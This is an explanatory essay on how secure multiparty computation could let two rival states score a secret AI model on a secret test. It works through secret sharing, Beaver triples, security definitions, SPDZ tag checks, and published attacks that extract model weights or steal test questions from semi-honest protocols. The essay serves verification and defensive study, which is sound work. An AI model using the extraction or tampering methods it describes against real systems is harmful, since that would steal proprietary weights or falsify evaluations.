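# Semi-Honest, Covert and Malicious Security in Secure Computation Between Rival States

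## What secure computation would do for two rival states

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the output. Andrew Yao introduced it in 1982 with the millionaires' problem, in which two rich people find out who is richer without telling each other what they own. For decades it remained mostly theoretical because it required so much computation. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, counts a Danish sugar-beet auction of 2008 as the first real application, and mentions a later study in which Estonian government agencies analysed linked education and tax data. The participants in each case had reasons to keep their figures private, but they lived under one government and could have gone to court, which rival states cannot do.

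Suppose state A has trained an AI model and keeps its weights secret. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model behaves. State B has written a secret set of test questions, perhaps on making nerve agents or breaking into power grids, and wants to know how capable A's model is at these tasks. The two states have agreed that both will learn the model's score on the test and nothing else.

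A mainly fears that B will steal the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model, and B would get for free what A paid a great deal to train. B wants to keep its questions secret because they may contain dangerous knowledge or show which steps B's weapons experts consider hard. If A sees the questions early, it can also train the model to fail them, and the score then means very little. Both states also fear a false score. A could push the score down to hide a capability, and B could push it up to support an accusation.

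If A hands over the weights, or B the questions, one of these fears comes true at once. A neutral referee could take both, but it is hard to think of one that both states would trust. Arms control negotiators faced the same problem. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay that applies that history to AI, describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections gave assurance but also opportunities for espionage, and the treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests, the category that needed inspecting. The essay calls for AI monitoring with "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can separate the agreed fact from everything around it and check that nothing else went out. According to the essay, it is still conjecture whether anyone can monitor large computing clusters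 this way against a hostile state. MPC attempts the separation for something much narrower, a single score.

### Sharing a secret and multiplying shares

Many MPC protocols are based on secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces, one for each party, so that too few pieces reveal nothing about it. For example, let all arithmetic be modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count and 107 becomes 7. Suppose one of A's weights is x = 7. To share it, A picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 52, keeps it, and sends B the number that brings the sum to 7, which is 55. B learns nothing about x from the 55, because A's random choice would have produced 55 with probability 1/100 whatever the weight was. B then shares its own input, y = 6, by sending A 81 and keeping 25.

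The parties can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. To add 7 and 6, A adds its two shares and gets 52 + 81 = 33 (modulo 100), B gets 55 + 25 = 80, and 33 + 80 = 13. Each party can also multiply its shares by a number that both know, also without messages.

Multiplying two secret values is harder, because (52 + 55) × (81 + 25) contains products such as 52 × 25, where A holds one factor and B holds the other. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c = ab. Each party holds a share of all three numbers, but neither knows the numbers themselves. For example, if a = 12 and b = 35, then c = 420, which is 20 modulo 100.

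| Value | A's share | B's share | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 52 | 55 | 7 |
| y | 81 | 25 | 6 |
| a | 40 | 72 | 12 |
| b | 90 | 45 | 35 |
| c | 63 | 57 | 20 |
| ε = x − a | 12 | 83 | 95 |
| δ = y − b | 91 | 80 | 71 |
| z = xy | 98 | 44 | 42 |

The multiplication then runs as follows.

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. This gives the shares of ε and δ in the table.
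2. The parties send each other these shares and add them up. Both now know that ε = 95 and δ = 71.
3. Each party computes its share of z = c + εb + δa + εδ, using its own shares of a, b and c. Only one of them, here A, adds the last term, since both know it in full. A gets 63 + 95 × 90 + 71 × 40 + 95 × 71 = 18,198, or 98. B gets 57 + 95 × 45 + 71 × 72 = 9,444, or 44.

The shares 98 and 44 add up to 42 modulo 100, which is 7 × 6. The formula is the product (a + ε)(b + δ) multiplied out, and *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) uses it to run language models on data shared between two parties. The two numbers that the parties open give nothing away, because each is a factor minus a random number that nobody knows. If the parties masked a second weight with the same a, the difference between the two openings would equal the difference between the two weights, so every multiplication needs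 a fresh triple.

Triples do not depend on the weights or the questions, so A and B can make them days ahead, before B has even chosen its test. Protocols therefore produce the triples in a preprocessing, or offline, phase. The online phase begins once the inputs exist. In it, the two states split the inputs into shares, exchange masked values and do arithmetic on the shares. Most of the heavy cryptography happens in preprocessing, because two states with no trusted supplier of triples have to make them jointly, without either seeing a, b or c.

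The same basic method works for a real model at a larger scale. The modulus is usually a large power of two, and whole numbers stand in for fractions. A language model also contains steps that are neither additions nor multiplications, and these need their own protocols. After the last step, A and B each hold a share of the score, and they exchange the shares and add them. In the ordinary form of such a protocol, both parties must know which function they are computing, so B learns the architecture of A's model from the start, including the number and size of its layers, but none of its weights.

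### What "secure" means

Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an ideal model, because a list of possible attacks would never be complete. In the ideal model, A and B each give their input to an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy third party, who computes the score, tells it to both and forgets everything else. A protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more against it than in the ideal model.

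The precise version uses a simulator. For every attacker on the real protocol there must exist a counterpart, the simulator, that operates only in the ideal model and yet produces the same result:

(what the attacker saw, what the honest party got out) in reality ≈ (what the simulator produces, what the honest party gets out) in the ideal model

The sign ≈ means that no feasible computation can tell the two sides apart. Suppose B is the attacker. The simulator gets B's questions and the score, which B would also know in the ideal model. From these it must produce a convincing record of every message B receives. The 55 in the example is easy to simulate because any random number will do. If the simulator can produce the whole record, B could have produced it too, and so learned nothing new from the real messages. The comparison includes the honest party's output because A and B want a correct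 score as well as secrecy. A protocol that kept every weight hidden but let B alter A's copy of the score would fail the test.

The definition also allows B to learn whatever it can work out from the score alone. One score on a thousand questions reveals little, but if B may run a thousand tests of one question each, it learns exactly which questions the model can answer, without any breach of the protocol's security. A treaty would have to limit the number of runs. The ideal third party also does not check whether the inputs are the right ones. If A submits a weaker model than the one it uses, the third party correctly scores the weaker model.

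Another choice is what behavior to assume of an attacker, and there are three standard models. Semi-honest security protects against a party that follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn more from the messages it sees. Malicious security protects against a party that may deviate from the protocol in any way. Covert security also allows for any deviation but guarantees only that the protocol catches cheating with at least a stated probability.

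The number of corrupt parties is a separate choice, and designers can combine it with any of the three security models. Varkel gives an example in which three servers hold the number 25 as the shares 57, 13 and 55, and no two servers can work out the number together. In that setting, designers can debate whether one server or two might collude with an attacker. With only two parties, A and B, each must assume that the other is corrupt, so an honest majority is impossible.

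### Cryptography in plans for AI agreements

Research on how states could verify an AI agreement has covered cases close to that of A and B, mostly with hardware solutions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider countries that evaluate each other's models and name three difficulties: confirming that the model is the correct one, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having evaluations that measure what they should. MPC addresses only the second. To secure the process, they suggest trusted execution environments, or enclaves, which are sealed areas of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved and show neither side the other's data. They add that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

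An enclave has already hosted a similar test. The 2025 paper *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic supplied a model, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied evaluation code and biology questions, and the non-profit OpenMined put them all into an enclave. The enclave issued certificates that it had run only the approved code, and the evaluation took less than two hours. However, GPT-2 and questions from a public dataset stood in for the secrets, so nobody had a reason to attack.

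Using an enclave requires the two states to trust its manufacturer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of chip-based controls, notes that the security features of NVIDIA's H100 chip start from keys fused onto the chip at manufacture. A government that suspects an American company of working with American intelligence has little reason to believe a certificate that depends on such keys. MPC relies on mathematics instead of trust in a manufacturer, but it requires much more computing and communication.

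Other studies emphasise other methods. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification, which use security features in chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They would like states to declare their large-scale computing through technologies that preserve confidentiality, and expect that states could get around the chip and device layers until much more research is done. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report unauthorised use. None is a joint computation on secret inputs, presumably because these methods are meant to find hidden data centres and forbidden training runs, whereas B wants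 to know what a declared model can do.

When this literature does propose cryptography, it is usually for something other than computing on secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites proposals that large training runs start only after all parties have signed cryptographically, which would give each party a veto. It also reports that the researcher Yonadav Shavit considers zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, too inefficient for checking training runs, and that he prefers a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Such proofs are further developed for running a model than for training one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it, and the company suggests that these proofs could help verify limits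 on the pace of AI development. They would help B know which model had answered, but a provider that computes the answers itself still has to see the questions.

No government seems to have publicly proposed that two states use MPC to compute a score, or anything else about an AI model. The evidence for this is weak, since it rests only on a lack of press reports, and diplomats might well raise such an idea in private first. Some advice to governments does support verification in general. Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the United States, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, to speed up technologies that would make agreements possible between "mutually distrustful parties".

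### Precedents in arms control and in orbit

Cryptographers have designed tools for states before, especially for nuclear declarations. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes an escrow that lets North Korea commit to a list of its nuclear sites now and reveal it later. The United States wants a complete list, but North Korea will not hand one over because it could serve as a list of targets. The escrow uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find another text that produces the same string.

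One proposal lays a grid over North Korea, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, 151,200 in all. For each point, North Korea hashes a record of what is there, even if that is nothing, together with a random number so that nobody can identify the record by hashing guesses. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one string remains. It publishes only this string, which is 256 or 512 bits long. To reveal a site, it shows the record and the few hashes that connect it to the published string. The other sites, out of an estimated 100 to 200 in all, stay hidden. If the Americans suspect a place that North Korea has not yet revealed, they name the coordinates and North Korea proves what it declared there. Inspectors still have to visit, because the hashes prove only what North Korea declared, which may be false.

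The proposal extends *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017). *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds zero-knowledge proofs to cryptographic commitments, so that a state could show that its warheads comply with a treaty without disclosing the warhead data. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, sketches how a state without a treaty partner could periodically show that missile silos are empty, using protected declarations and satellite images. All of these are designs on paper, and none has two states compute jointly on secrets that each keeps from the other.

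Satellite operators have come nearer to that. In 2009 an American and a Russian satellite collided and left more than 2,000 trackable fragments. Better collision warnings need precise orbital data, which operators often keep private for commercial or security reasons. In 2010, Scientific American reports, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, set teams of cryptographers to work on MPC for sharing satellite data. RAND's *Achieving Higher-Fidelity Conjunction Analyses Using Cryptography to Improve Information Sharing* examined whether two operators could compute a collision probability with MPC. *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) showed that they could, using an MPC system called Sharemind. In *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016), one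 analysis took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

The Estonian company Cybernetica, which makes Sharemind, has taken the idea furthest. Its paper *A safer space* describes a 2015 prototype under a DARPA programme and then ShareSat, a project supported by the European Space Agency (ESA). In October 2025 Cybernetica put ShareSat at technology readiness level 4, meaning it had worked in the laboratory, and was looking for a collision-avoidance service to adopt it. Varkel's thesis, part of this project, gives an idea of the remaining work. On real orbits from ESA, the old method of estimating a satellite's position between two measurements missed by about 15 kilometres on average. A method using six measurements, also computed on secret shares, missed by 3 centimetres, well within the required metre.

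Cybernetica's *Estimate satellite collision probability on encrypted trajectories* advertises that the tool helps "achieve trust among nation states". That is a vendor's hope, and the comparison with A and B is imperfect anyway. A few orbits are far less data than a model's weights. An operator that enters a false orbit also puts its own satellite at risk, whereas state A may have a dangerous capability to hide. ShareSat splits the orbits among three separately controlled servers with semi-honest security, so the orbits stay private only if the servers follow the protocol and do not pool their shares.

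## Semi-honest security: protection only if everyone follows the protocol

ShareSat relies on semi-honest security, the weakest of the three standard models. If A and B both follow the protocol exactly, it keeps the weights and the questions secret and delivers the right score. If either state changes even one message, the guarantee no longer applies.

### The exact definition

Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, states the definition in terms of a party's view of the run, which consists of its input, its random choices and every message it received. Let x be A's weights, y B's questions and s the score. A protocol is secure against semi-honest parties if two efficient programs, S_A and S_B, exist such that for all weights and questions

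(S_A(x, s), s) ≈ (view of A, scores that A and B obtain)

(S_B(y, s), s) ≈ (view of B, scores that A and B obtain)

S_A and S_B are simulators of the kind already described. The general definition needs a simulator for every possible attacker, but the semi-honest model fixes what an attacker does, so one for each party is enough. The model also assumes that each party enters its real data, so the simulator has a single correct score to work from.

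Suppose the multiplication of 7 and 6 in the earlier table were the whole computation, and both parties learned the result, 42. A sent B four numbers: 55 as B's share of the weight, 12 and 91 to open ε and δ, and 98 as A's own share of the result. The simulator for B is given only 6 and 42. It draws random numbers in place of 55, 12, 91 and B's shares of the triple, then does B's calculation with them. If this gives B a share of 70 in the result, the simulator sets A's last message to 72, because 70 + 72 is 42 modulo 100. The simulated records have exactly the same probabilities as real ones. B can still conclude that the weight is 7 or 57, the only numbers that give 42 when multiplied by 6 modulo 100. The definition permits this because B can work it out from its own input and the output alone.

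The proof for a whole transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, has the same form. In *EncFormer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) treat the model as a chain of smaller protocols, each with its own simulator. They replace the real messages with simulated ones, one protocol at a time, and show that no test can detect any of the replacements.

Semi-honest security would protect A and B against leaks through their messages and stored records of them. B's intelligence service could study the logs of B's machine for years and learn nothing about A's weights beyond what the score reveals, as long as it cannot break the encryption that produced the triples. Lindell considers this sufficient for parties who "essentially trust each other" and want to ensure that no record of their data is found elsewhere.

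The definition doesn't cover signals outside the view, such as how long a machine took to answer or how much power it drew. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, examined 62 systems published since 2022. They note that input length and traffic volume can leak even when all the data is encrypted, and that researchers treat such leaks inconsistently. Unless B padded its questions to a common length, A would at least learn how long they are.

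Semi-honest security also does not cover what a party can infer from the output. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) recovered the weights of neural networks from their outputs alone, and concluded that secure inference, which uses cryptography to run a model on private data, wrongly assumes this is impossible. The attack needed detailed numerical outputs, so returning only a label would have stopped it. A single score for a whole test reveals even less.

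Some fast systems fail the definition even when everyone follows the protocol. Steps other than addition and multiplication take 75 to 90 percent of the running time in secure inference, so several systems let the client compute them on unencrypted intermediate values. The server first shuffles these values to protect the weights. 100 values have more than 10^157 possible orders, and designers thought guessing the right one was hopeless. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require guessing. The client obtains several sets of intermediate values that differ only slightly, matches them up by size, and then solves equations for the weights. The attack recovered close copies of the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, two small language models, for about one dollar in queries. No simulator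 could have produced the shuffled values from the prompt and the answer alone, so these systems never met the formal definition of semi-honest security.

### One wrong number

In the multiplication of 7 and 6, B sent A the number 83 as its share of ε. If B sends 84 instead, both parties continue with ε = 96. A's share of the result is then 59 and B's is 89, which together make 48, or 8 × 6. B has raised A's weight from 7 to 8 without knowing what it was. A cannot notice the change, because 84 is as likely a share as 83. A could alter B's number in the same way.

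Falsifying the result is even easier. After the last step, A holds 98 and B holds 44. If B sends its share first, A learns that the true result is 42 and can choose the result B gets. If A sends 76 instead of 98, B computes 20. A also announces 20, so B has no reason to object. If A sends first, B can reply with 92 instead of 44. A then computes 90, and A's own copy of the result confirms B's accusation.

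Changing a number can also leak a secret. When B raised the weight by 1, the result rose by 6, which is the number that the weight was multiplied by. In this example, the result reveals that number anyway. But in a large neural network, such products are intermediate values that neither party sees in the ideal model. A cheating party that can shift one of them and see how the score changes can use that change to measure the hidden values.

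### Cheating clients and cheating servers

Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues turned this into an attack on neural networks in their 2021 paper on MUSE, a system designed to withstand it. The client, which has the data, corresponds to state B, and the server, which has the model, corresponds to state A. The protocols they attacked used homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, for the multiplications and MPC for the remaining steps. According to *SIMC*, by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, the attack lets a malicious client extract the server's whole model.

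The MUSE client shifts the intermediate values until the network behaves like a system of linear equations, then solves the equations for the weights. According to *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), this takes 1/n_c runs per weight, where n_c appears to be the number of classes the model distinguishes. With ten classes, one run would then reveal ten weights, since each output supplies one equation. The attack recovers the exact weights of networks up to ten layers deep, provided the server returns a numerical value for every class.

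Chen and Fan's attack works on a network of any depth, even when the server returns only a label. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, it needed fewer than 50 protocol runs per weight and recovered the weights with an average error below 0.03 percent. The server cannot detect the client's tampering, because the encryption that hides the client's data also hides changes to it. Exact extraction is impossible against an ordinary online model, so the semi-honest protocol protected the weights from a dishonest client less well than using no cryptography would have.

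Limiting the number of runs would help State A a good deal. ResNet-18 has almost 12 million weights, so recovering them all at close to 50 runs each would take several hundred million runs. State B gets one score between 0 and 1,000 per run, or about ten bits. Even if B manipulated the protocol so that the final message contained an internal value instead, it would get perhaps 64 bits per run from a model with billions of weights.

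B's questions are more exposed. In *Conan*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that a dishonest server can steal the client's input while still returning the correct answer. They work out two examples on paper. One concerns garbled circuits, in which one party encrypts a small computation and the other carries it out without seeing the values. In ABY and Delphi, two well-known systems, the server does the encrypting, and the client cannot tell whether the server encrypted the agreed computation. A dishonest server can substitute a computation that gives it an intermediate value without the mask that should hide it. The server then finishes the calculation alone and adjusts its share so that the client receives the right answer.

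The other example is oblivious transfer, which lets a receiver pick one of two messages without the sender learning which. In the version that Chen and colleagues examine, a receiver that generates one of its random numbers improperly can read both messages. The well-known systems CrypTFlow2 and Cheetah use oblivious transfer with the server as receiver in some steps.

Some researchers have proposed combining semi-honest protocols with checks on the accuracy of answers. Chen and colleagues object that the server can pass any such check by answering correctly. A single run could therefore expose B's whole test. Das and colleagues mention recent attacks that reconstruct inputs from intermediate values, so it would be unwise to assume that these values are unreadable. B could plant questions with known answers and find nothing wrong, and A could then train its model to fail the test the next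 time. Limiting the number of runs would not prevent this, because one run could be enough. Conan has its own remedy, which starts with the server committing to its model.

### Why most systems still assume it

Despite these attacks, Das and colleagues find that most systems for private transformer inference assume semi-honest parties. Published tests mostly cover two-party protocols and models the size of BERT, a small language model from 2018. New papers often justify the semi-honest assumption by precedent. In *SecureRouter*, Zhang and colleagues call it standard and point to its use in established frameworks. *DegreeSpar* (2026), a method for skipping part of the computation, adopts it from the systems it builds on, and Zhu and colleagues do much the same in *EncFormer*.

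Overhead is probably the main reason. Chen and colleagues describe the overhead of general protocols against malicious parties as intolerable, and inference is already slow without it. They cite nearly 14 minutes for a language model with seven billion weights to produce one token, a piece of a word. Researchers may also not want their protocol to be the only slow one in a comparison table. A better reason, which Lindell gives, is that designers often build a semi-honest protocol first and strengthen it later.

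The semi-honest assumption also seems less strange in the situations these papers consider. Zhu and colleagues mention customers who send medical, legal and financial texts to a company running a model. The customer has a contract with the company and could sue. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, accept semi-honest security only for parties who largely trust each other, and list diplomacy among the settings where "honest behavior cannot be assumed".

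### Inspected code and watched machines

Semi-honest security requires only that the parties follow the protocol, whatever their reasons. Two states could therefore try to make cheating physically impossible and then run a semi-honest protocol. Engineers from both states would read the source code and install it on two machines, one for each state, in a building that both guard. A single cable would connect the machines. A joint commission would see the score first and release it only if it fell within the agreed range.

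This division of work is reasonable because inspection would prevent changed messages, and the protocol would make the records useless to anyone who studied them. A semi-honest protocol would also use far fewer resources than one that withstands cheating. The two states could instead inspect one machine together, load both secrets onto it and destroy it afterwards, but that machine would hold everything in readable form. With two machines and MPC, hidden software on A's machine could copy all the data there and still reveal nothing about B's questions beyond the score. Each state could also take its own machine home afterwards.

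The plan works only if the inspected code is the code that runs. Each state can compile the source code on its own computers and compare the resulting files bit by bit to confirm what the program contains. But the operating system, firmware and chips can still change what the program does, and a machine's report on its own software may be false. A certificate from an enclave would address some of these problems, but the states would again have to trust a chip manufacturer.

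Random numbers are a harder problem, because they can undermine a protocol even when the code is perfect. Lindell warns that a party may be able to break a semi-honest protocol completely by choosing its random numbers in a non-random way, as in the attack on oblivious transfer. To rule this out, A and B would have to check each other's random numbers, but those numbers hide the secrets. In the example, anyone who knows A's random 52 and B's 55 knows that the weight is 7. A can let B examine the device that generates the numbers, but not the numbers themselves, and a device can produce numbers that look random to everyone except its builder.

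Inspecting the machines can also expose secrets. A's machine holds the weights in readable form, so it is the one that B most wants to examine and A least wants to show. Instruments that search it for hidden transmitters might also pick up traces of what it is computing. B could examine it only before A loads the weights, and hidden software might become active only once they are loaded. To reduce this risk, A could bring ten identical machines, and B could pick one at random for the run and take the other nine apart. A single rigged machine would have a one in ten chance of being picked. Otherwise B would find it, assuming its experts can recognise a rigged chip. A would need the same right over B's machines.

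The commission that reviews the output would notice if the final message were not a score. It could not tell a true 300 from a 700 that A had lowered to 300, or detect that A had stolen the questions while returning the correct score. It also could not review the traffic between the machines, because masked numbers look random by design. For the model with seven billion weights, Chen and colleagues cite 5.64 gigabytes of traffic per token. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 14 gigabytes. Software that B had hidden in A's machine could therefore, in principle, send B the whole model disguised as random shares while the model produced a handful of tokens. MPC traffic lacks the "filterability" called for in the War on the Rocks essay, since A cannot confirm that what leaves its machine contains only the score.

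A could check its own machine after the run. If it recorded its random numbers and all incoming messages, it could repeat its part on another machine and compare the outgoing messages. This would expose the hidden software, but only after the weights were gone. A could not use this method to check whether B's machine had followed the protocol, because it would need B's questions and random numbers.

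## Malicious security and how SPDZ detects tampering

Malicious security guarantees that a protocol holds up against any message the other side might send. With this guarantee, A and B could each write their own software and run it on their own hardware, and would have no reason to inspect each other's machines. It also would not matter how the other state picked its random numbers, which inspection could not establish.

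### What the attacker may still do

The definition again compares the real protocol with an ideal model, but the attacker now has some influence over the ideal run. If B is the attacker, that run goes as follows.

1. A gives the trusted third party its weights. B gives it any questions it likes, whether or not they are the ones A expects.
2. The third party computes the score and tells B.
3. B tells the third party to continue or to stop. If B chooses to continue, A also gets the score. If B chooses to stop, A learns only that the run ended without a result.

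A protocol has malicious security with abort if, for every feasible strategy of an attacking B, some simulator in this ideal model reproduces both what B ends up with and what A gets, closely enough that no feasible computation can distinguish them from the results of a real run. The same must hold with A as the attacker. In the semi-honest case the simulator could take B's questions as given, but a malicious B may send messages that no honest run would contain. The simulator must then work out from those messages which questions B is in effect using, and submit those questions.

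Aumann and Lindell treat an attack as successful cheating if it achieves something in reality that it could not achieve in the ideal model. Raising A's weight from 7 to 8 and changing A's copy of the score are therefore both cheating. In the ideal model, B also has to submit its questions before it learns anything, so it cannot adapt them to A's weights. When B decides whether to stop, it knows only its own questions and the score. A protocol that meets the definition therefore cannot leak A's weights through which runs fail.

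Each state's ability to stop the run is still a weakness. Suppose B expects a high score that would support an accusation, but the model scores low. B can stop the run so that A never gets the result that would have cleared A. In *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) treat this and slow speed as the two main drawbacks of protocols that withstand cheating by all parties but one. No protocol between two states can guarantee that it will finish, because either state can stop sending messages. A treaty could at least count a stopped run against the number of tests that B may conduct, though this would require a way to determine who stopped it.

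### One key and a tag on every value

By the time Aumann and Lindell wrote, cryptographers had long known that parties can compute any function with malicious security, but very few of the protocols were efficient enough to use. In 2012, Damgård, Pastro and colleagues introduced a much faster protocol in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption*. It became known as SPDZ, after their initials.

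SPDZ adds a message authentication code (MAC) to secret sharing. A MAC is a tag computed from a value and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce the right tag for a changed value. In SPDZ the key is a random number α, and the tag on a value x is the product αx. Neither party knows α, but each holds a share of it, along with shares of x and αx for every shared value x.

Earlier protocols gave each party its own key and tagged every share under every key, so the number of tags grew with the square of the number of parties. A single key for all values avoids this, but it creates what Damgård and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. The parties cannot check a tag without the key, but anyone who knows the key can forge tags. The researchers solve this by splitting the key into shares too and controlling the order in which the parties reveal information.

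The arithmetic has to be modulo a prime, so this example uses 101 instead of 100. The two values are x = 30 and y = 50, and the key is α = 7. The tag on x is 7 × 30 = 210, which is 8 modulo 101.

| Value | A's share | B's share | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| x | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| αx | 50 | 59 | 8 |
| y | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| αy | 10 | 37 | 47 |
| x + y | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| α(x + y) | 60 | 96 | 55 |
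| check value, if the parties open x as 30 | 61 | 40 | 0 |
| check value, if the parties open x as 35 | 46 | 20 | 66 |

Tags survive addition because αx + αy = α(x + y). Each party adds its two tag shares, 50 + 10 for A and 59 + 37 for B, and the results are shares of 55. This is the right tag for 80, since 7 × 80 = 560, which is 55 modulo 101. To multiply a shared value by a number both parties know, each party multiplies its shares of the value and the tag by that number. To add a known number, one party adds it to its share of the value, and each party multiplies the number by its share of α and adds the result to its tag share. The parties can do all of this without exchanging messages.

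Suppose the parties open x by sending each other their shares and adding them up. B adds 5 to its share and sends 23 instead of 18, so both parties get 35. To check this, each party multiplies the opened value by its share of the key and subtracts the result from its tag share. Modulo 101, A gets 50 − 35 × 3 = −55 = 46, and B gets 59 − 35 × 4 = −81 = 20. These check values add up to 66. If B had sent 18, they would have added up to αx − αx = 0.

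B's change of 5 made the sum −5α instead of 0, which is −35, or 66 modulo 101. To pass, B would have to add 5α = 35 to its check value and announce 55 instead of 20. But B knows only its own share of α, which is 4, and A's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Because 101 is prime, each possible α requires a different correction, so B has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the right one.

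B must also choose its check value before it sees A's. If A announced 46 first, B could pass the check by replying with 55. Both parties therefore commit to their check values first, for instance by sending a hash, as in the escrow designed for North Korea, and then reveal them.

The sum of 66 depends on α and on the 5 that B added, but not on x. A failed check therefore reveals nothing to B about the value B tampered with. It does reveal the key, because B can solve −5α = 66 to get α = 7. After a failed check, A must stop every computation that uses the same key.

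### Entering inputs

The parties also need tags on their inputs, which neither can make alone without knowing α. Preprocessing supplies shared random numbers that already have tags. Suppose A wants to enter the weight 30. The parties take one of these random numbers, r, and B sends A what it needs to learn that r is, say, 52. A announces 30 − 52 = −22, which is 79 modulo 101. The parties then add 79 to the shared r, which gives them shares of 30 and of its tag. B learns nothing about the weight from 79 because it does not know r.

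The simulator in the security proof also uses this step to extract an attacker's input. It simulates preprocessing, so it knows r and can add it to the announced number. Any number A announces becomes a valid input with a valid tag, so the tags protect A's weights from later changes but do not show that A entered the right ones.

### Multiplying now, checking later

Multiplication works as before, except that the three numbers of each Beaver triple now have tags. The parties open the masked factors ε and δ. The formula for the product z uses only additions and multiplications by opened numbers, so each party can compute its share of the tag on z from the tag shares it already has. In the semi-honest example, nobody could notice that B sent 84 instead of 83. In SPDZ, the same change would make the check fail, because the tag shares for ε would still belong to the true value.

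Checking every opened number immediately would add communication to every multiplication, so the parties continue with numbers that may be wrong and check them all before they open the score. A cheating B gains nothing from the delay, because until then it sees only masked numbers, which are random whether or not the computation has gone wrong. Damgård and colleagues complete the run in five steps.

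1. The parties open a random number e that neither knew before. They multiply the first opened value by e, the second by e², the third by e³, and so on, and add up the results. Each party combines its tag shares in the same way.
2. Each party commits to its combined tag share, and to its shares of the score and of the score's tag.
3. The parties open α.
4. They reveal the combined tag shares and check that these add up to α times the combined value. If not, they stop.
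5. They reveal their shares of the score and check its tag.

Without random multipliers, errors could cancel out. If B added 5 to one opened value and subtracted 5 from another, a plain sum would not change. If the multipliers are 20 and 33, the errors add up to 5 × 20 − 5 × 33 = −65, or 36 modulo 101, and the check fails unless B also guesses α. B cannot plan errors that will cancel, since the parties draw e only after opening all the values.

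By the time the parties open α, B has committed to everything it could use α to forge. B also cannot lie about its share of α, because each party holds a private key and α has a further tag under each of these keys. But once α is open, the parties cannot use it for another run. A 2013 version keeps α secret by having the parties compute check values on their shares, as in the table, so they can reuse the key.

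In the fifth step, B can wait for A's share of the score, add its own to learn the score, and then refuse to reveal its share. The ideal model also allows B to stop after seeing the result. If B reveals a false share instead, the tag does not match and A rejects the score. In the semi-honest protocol, B could use a false share to give A any result it wanted.

### Sacrificing triples

A valid tag shows that nobody has changed a number since it was tagged, but the number may have been wrong from the start. While the parties make triples, an attacker can add an error Δ, so that c = ab + Δ. The wrong c gets a correct tag, passes every tag check and shifts the product computed with that triple by Δ.

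SPDZ tests each triple against another one, which the parties then discard. Call the triple under test (a, b, c) and the other one (f, g, h). The parties first open a random number t. They then open ρ = ta − f and σ = b − g, and finally the value

tc − h − σf − ρg − σρ

If both triples are correct, the terms cancel and the result is 0. If c is wrong by Δ and h is wrong by Δ′, the result is tΔ − Δ′.

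For example, if a = 12, b = 35 and c = 19 modulo 101, then Δ is 3, because the correct c would be 16. The other triple, f = 20, g = 9 and h = 79, is correct. With t = 10, the parties open ρ = 100 and σ = 26. The final value is 190 − 79 − 520 − 900 − 2,600 = −3,909, which is 30 modulo 101, or 10 × 3. To hide the error, the attacker would have had to make h wrong by exactly 30 before anyone knew that t would be 10, and its chance of guessing that is one in 101.

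The parties cannot use the second triple for a multiplication afterwards, because f and g have already masked a and b. They therefore have to generate two triples for every one they can use, but they can test all the triples during preprocessing with a single t.

### Real error probabilities

A chance of one in 101 would be far too high for a treaty, so real protocols use much larger primes. Damgård and colleagues measured theirs with a 64-bit prime, which makes the chance of guessing α about one in 18 quintillion. B has only one guess, because a wrong one ends the run. B sees nothing before the end that would help it work out A's share of α, so even a state with unlimited computing power would have to guess. This holds only for the online phase, because the triples come from cryptography that a powerful enough computer could break.

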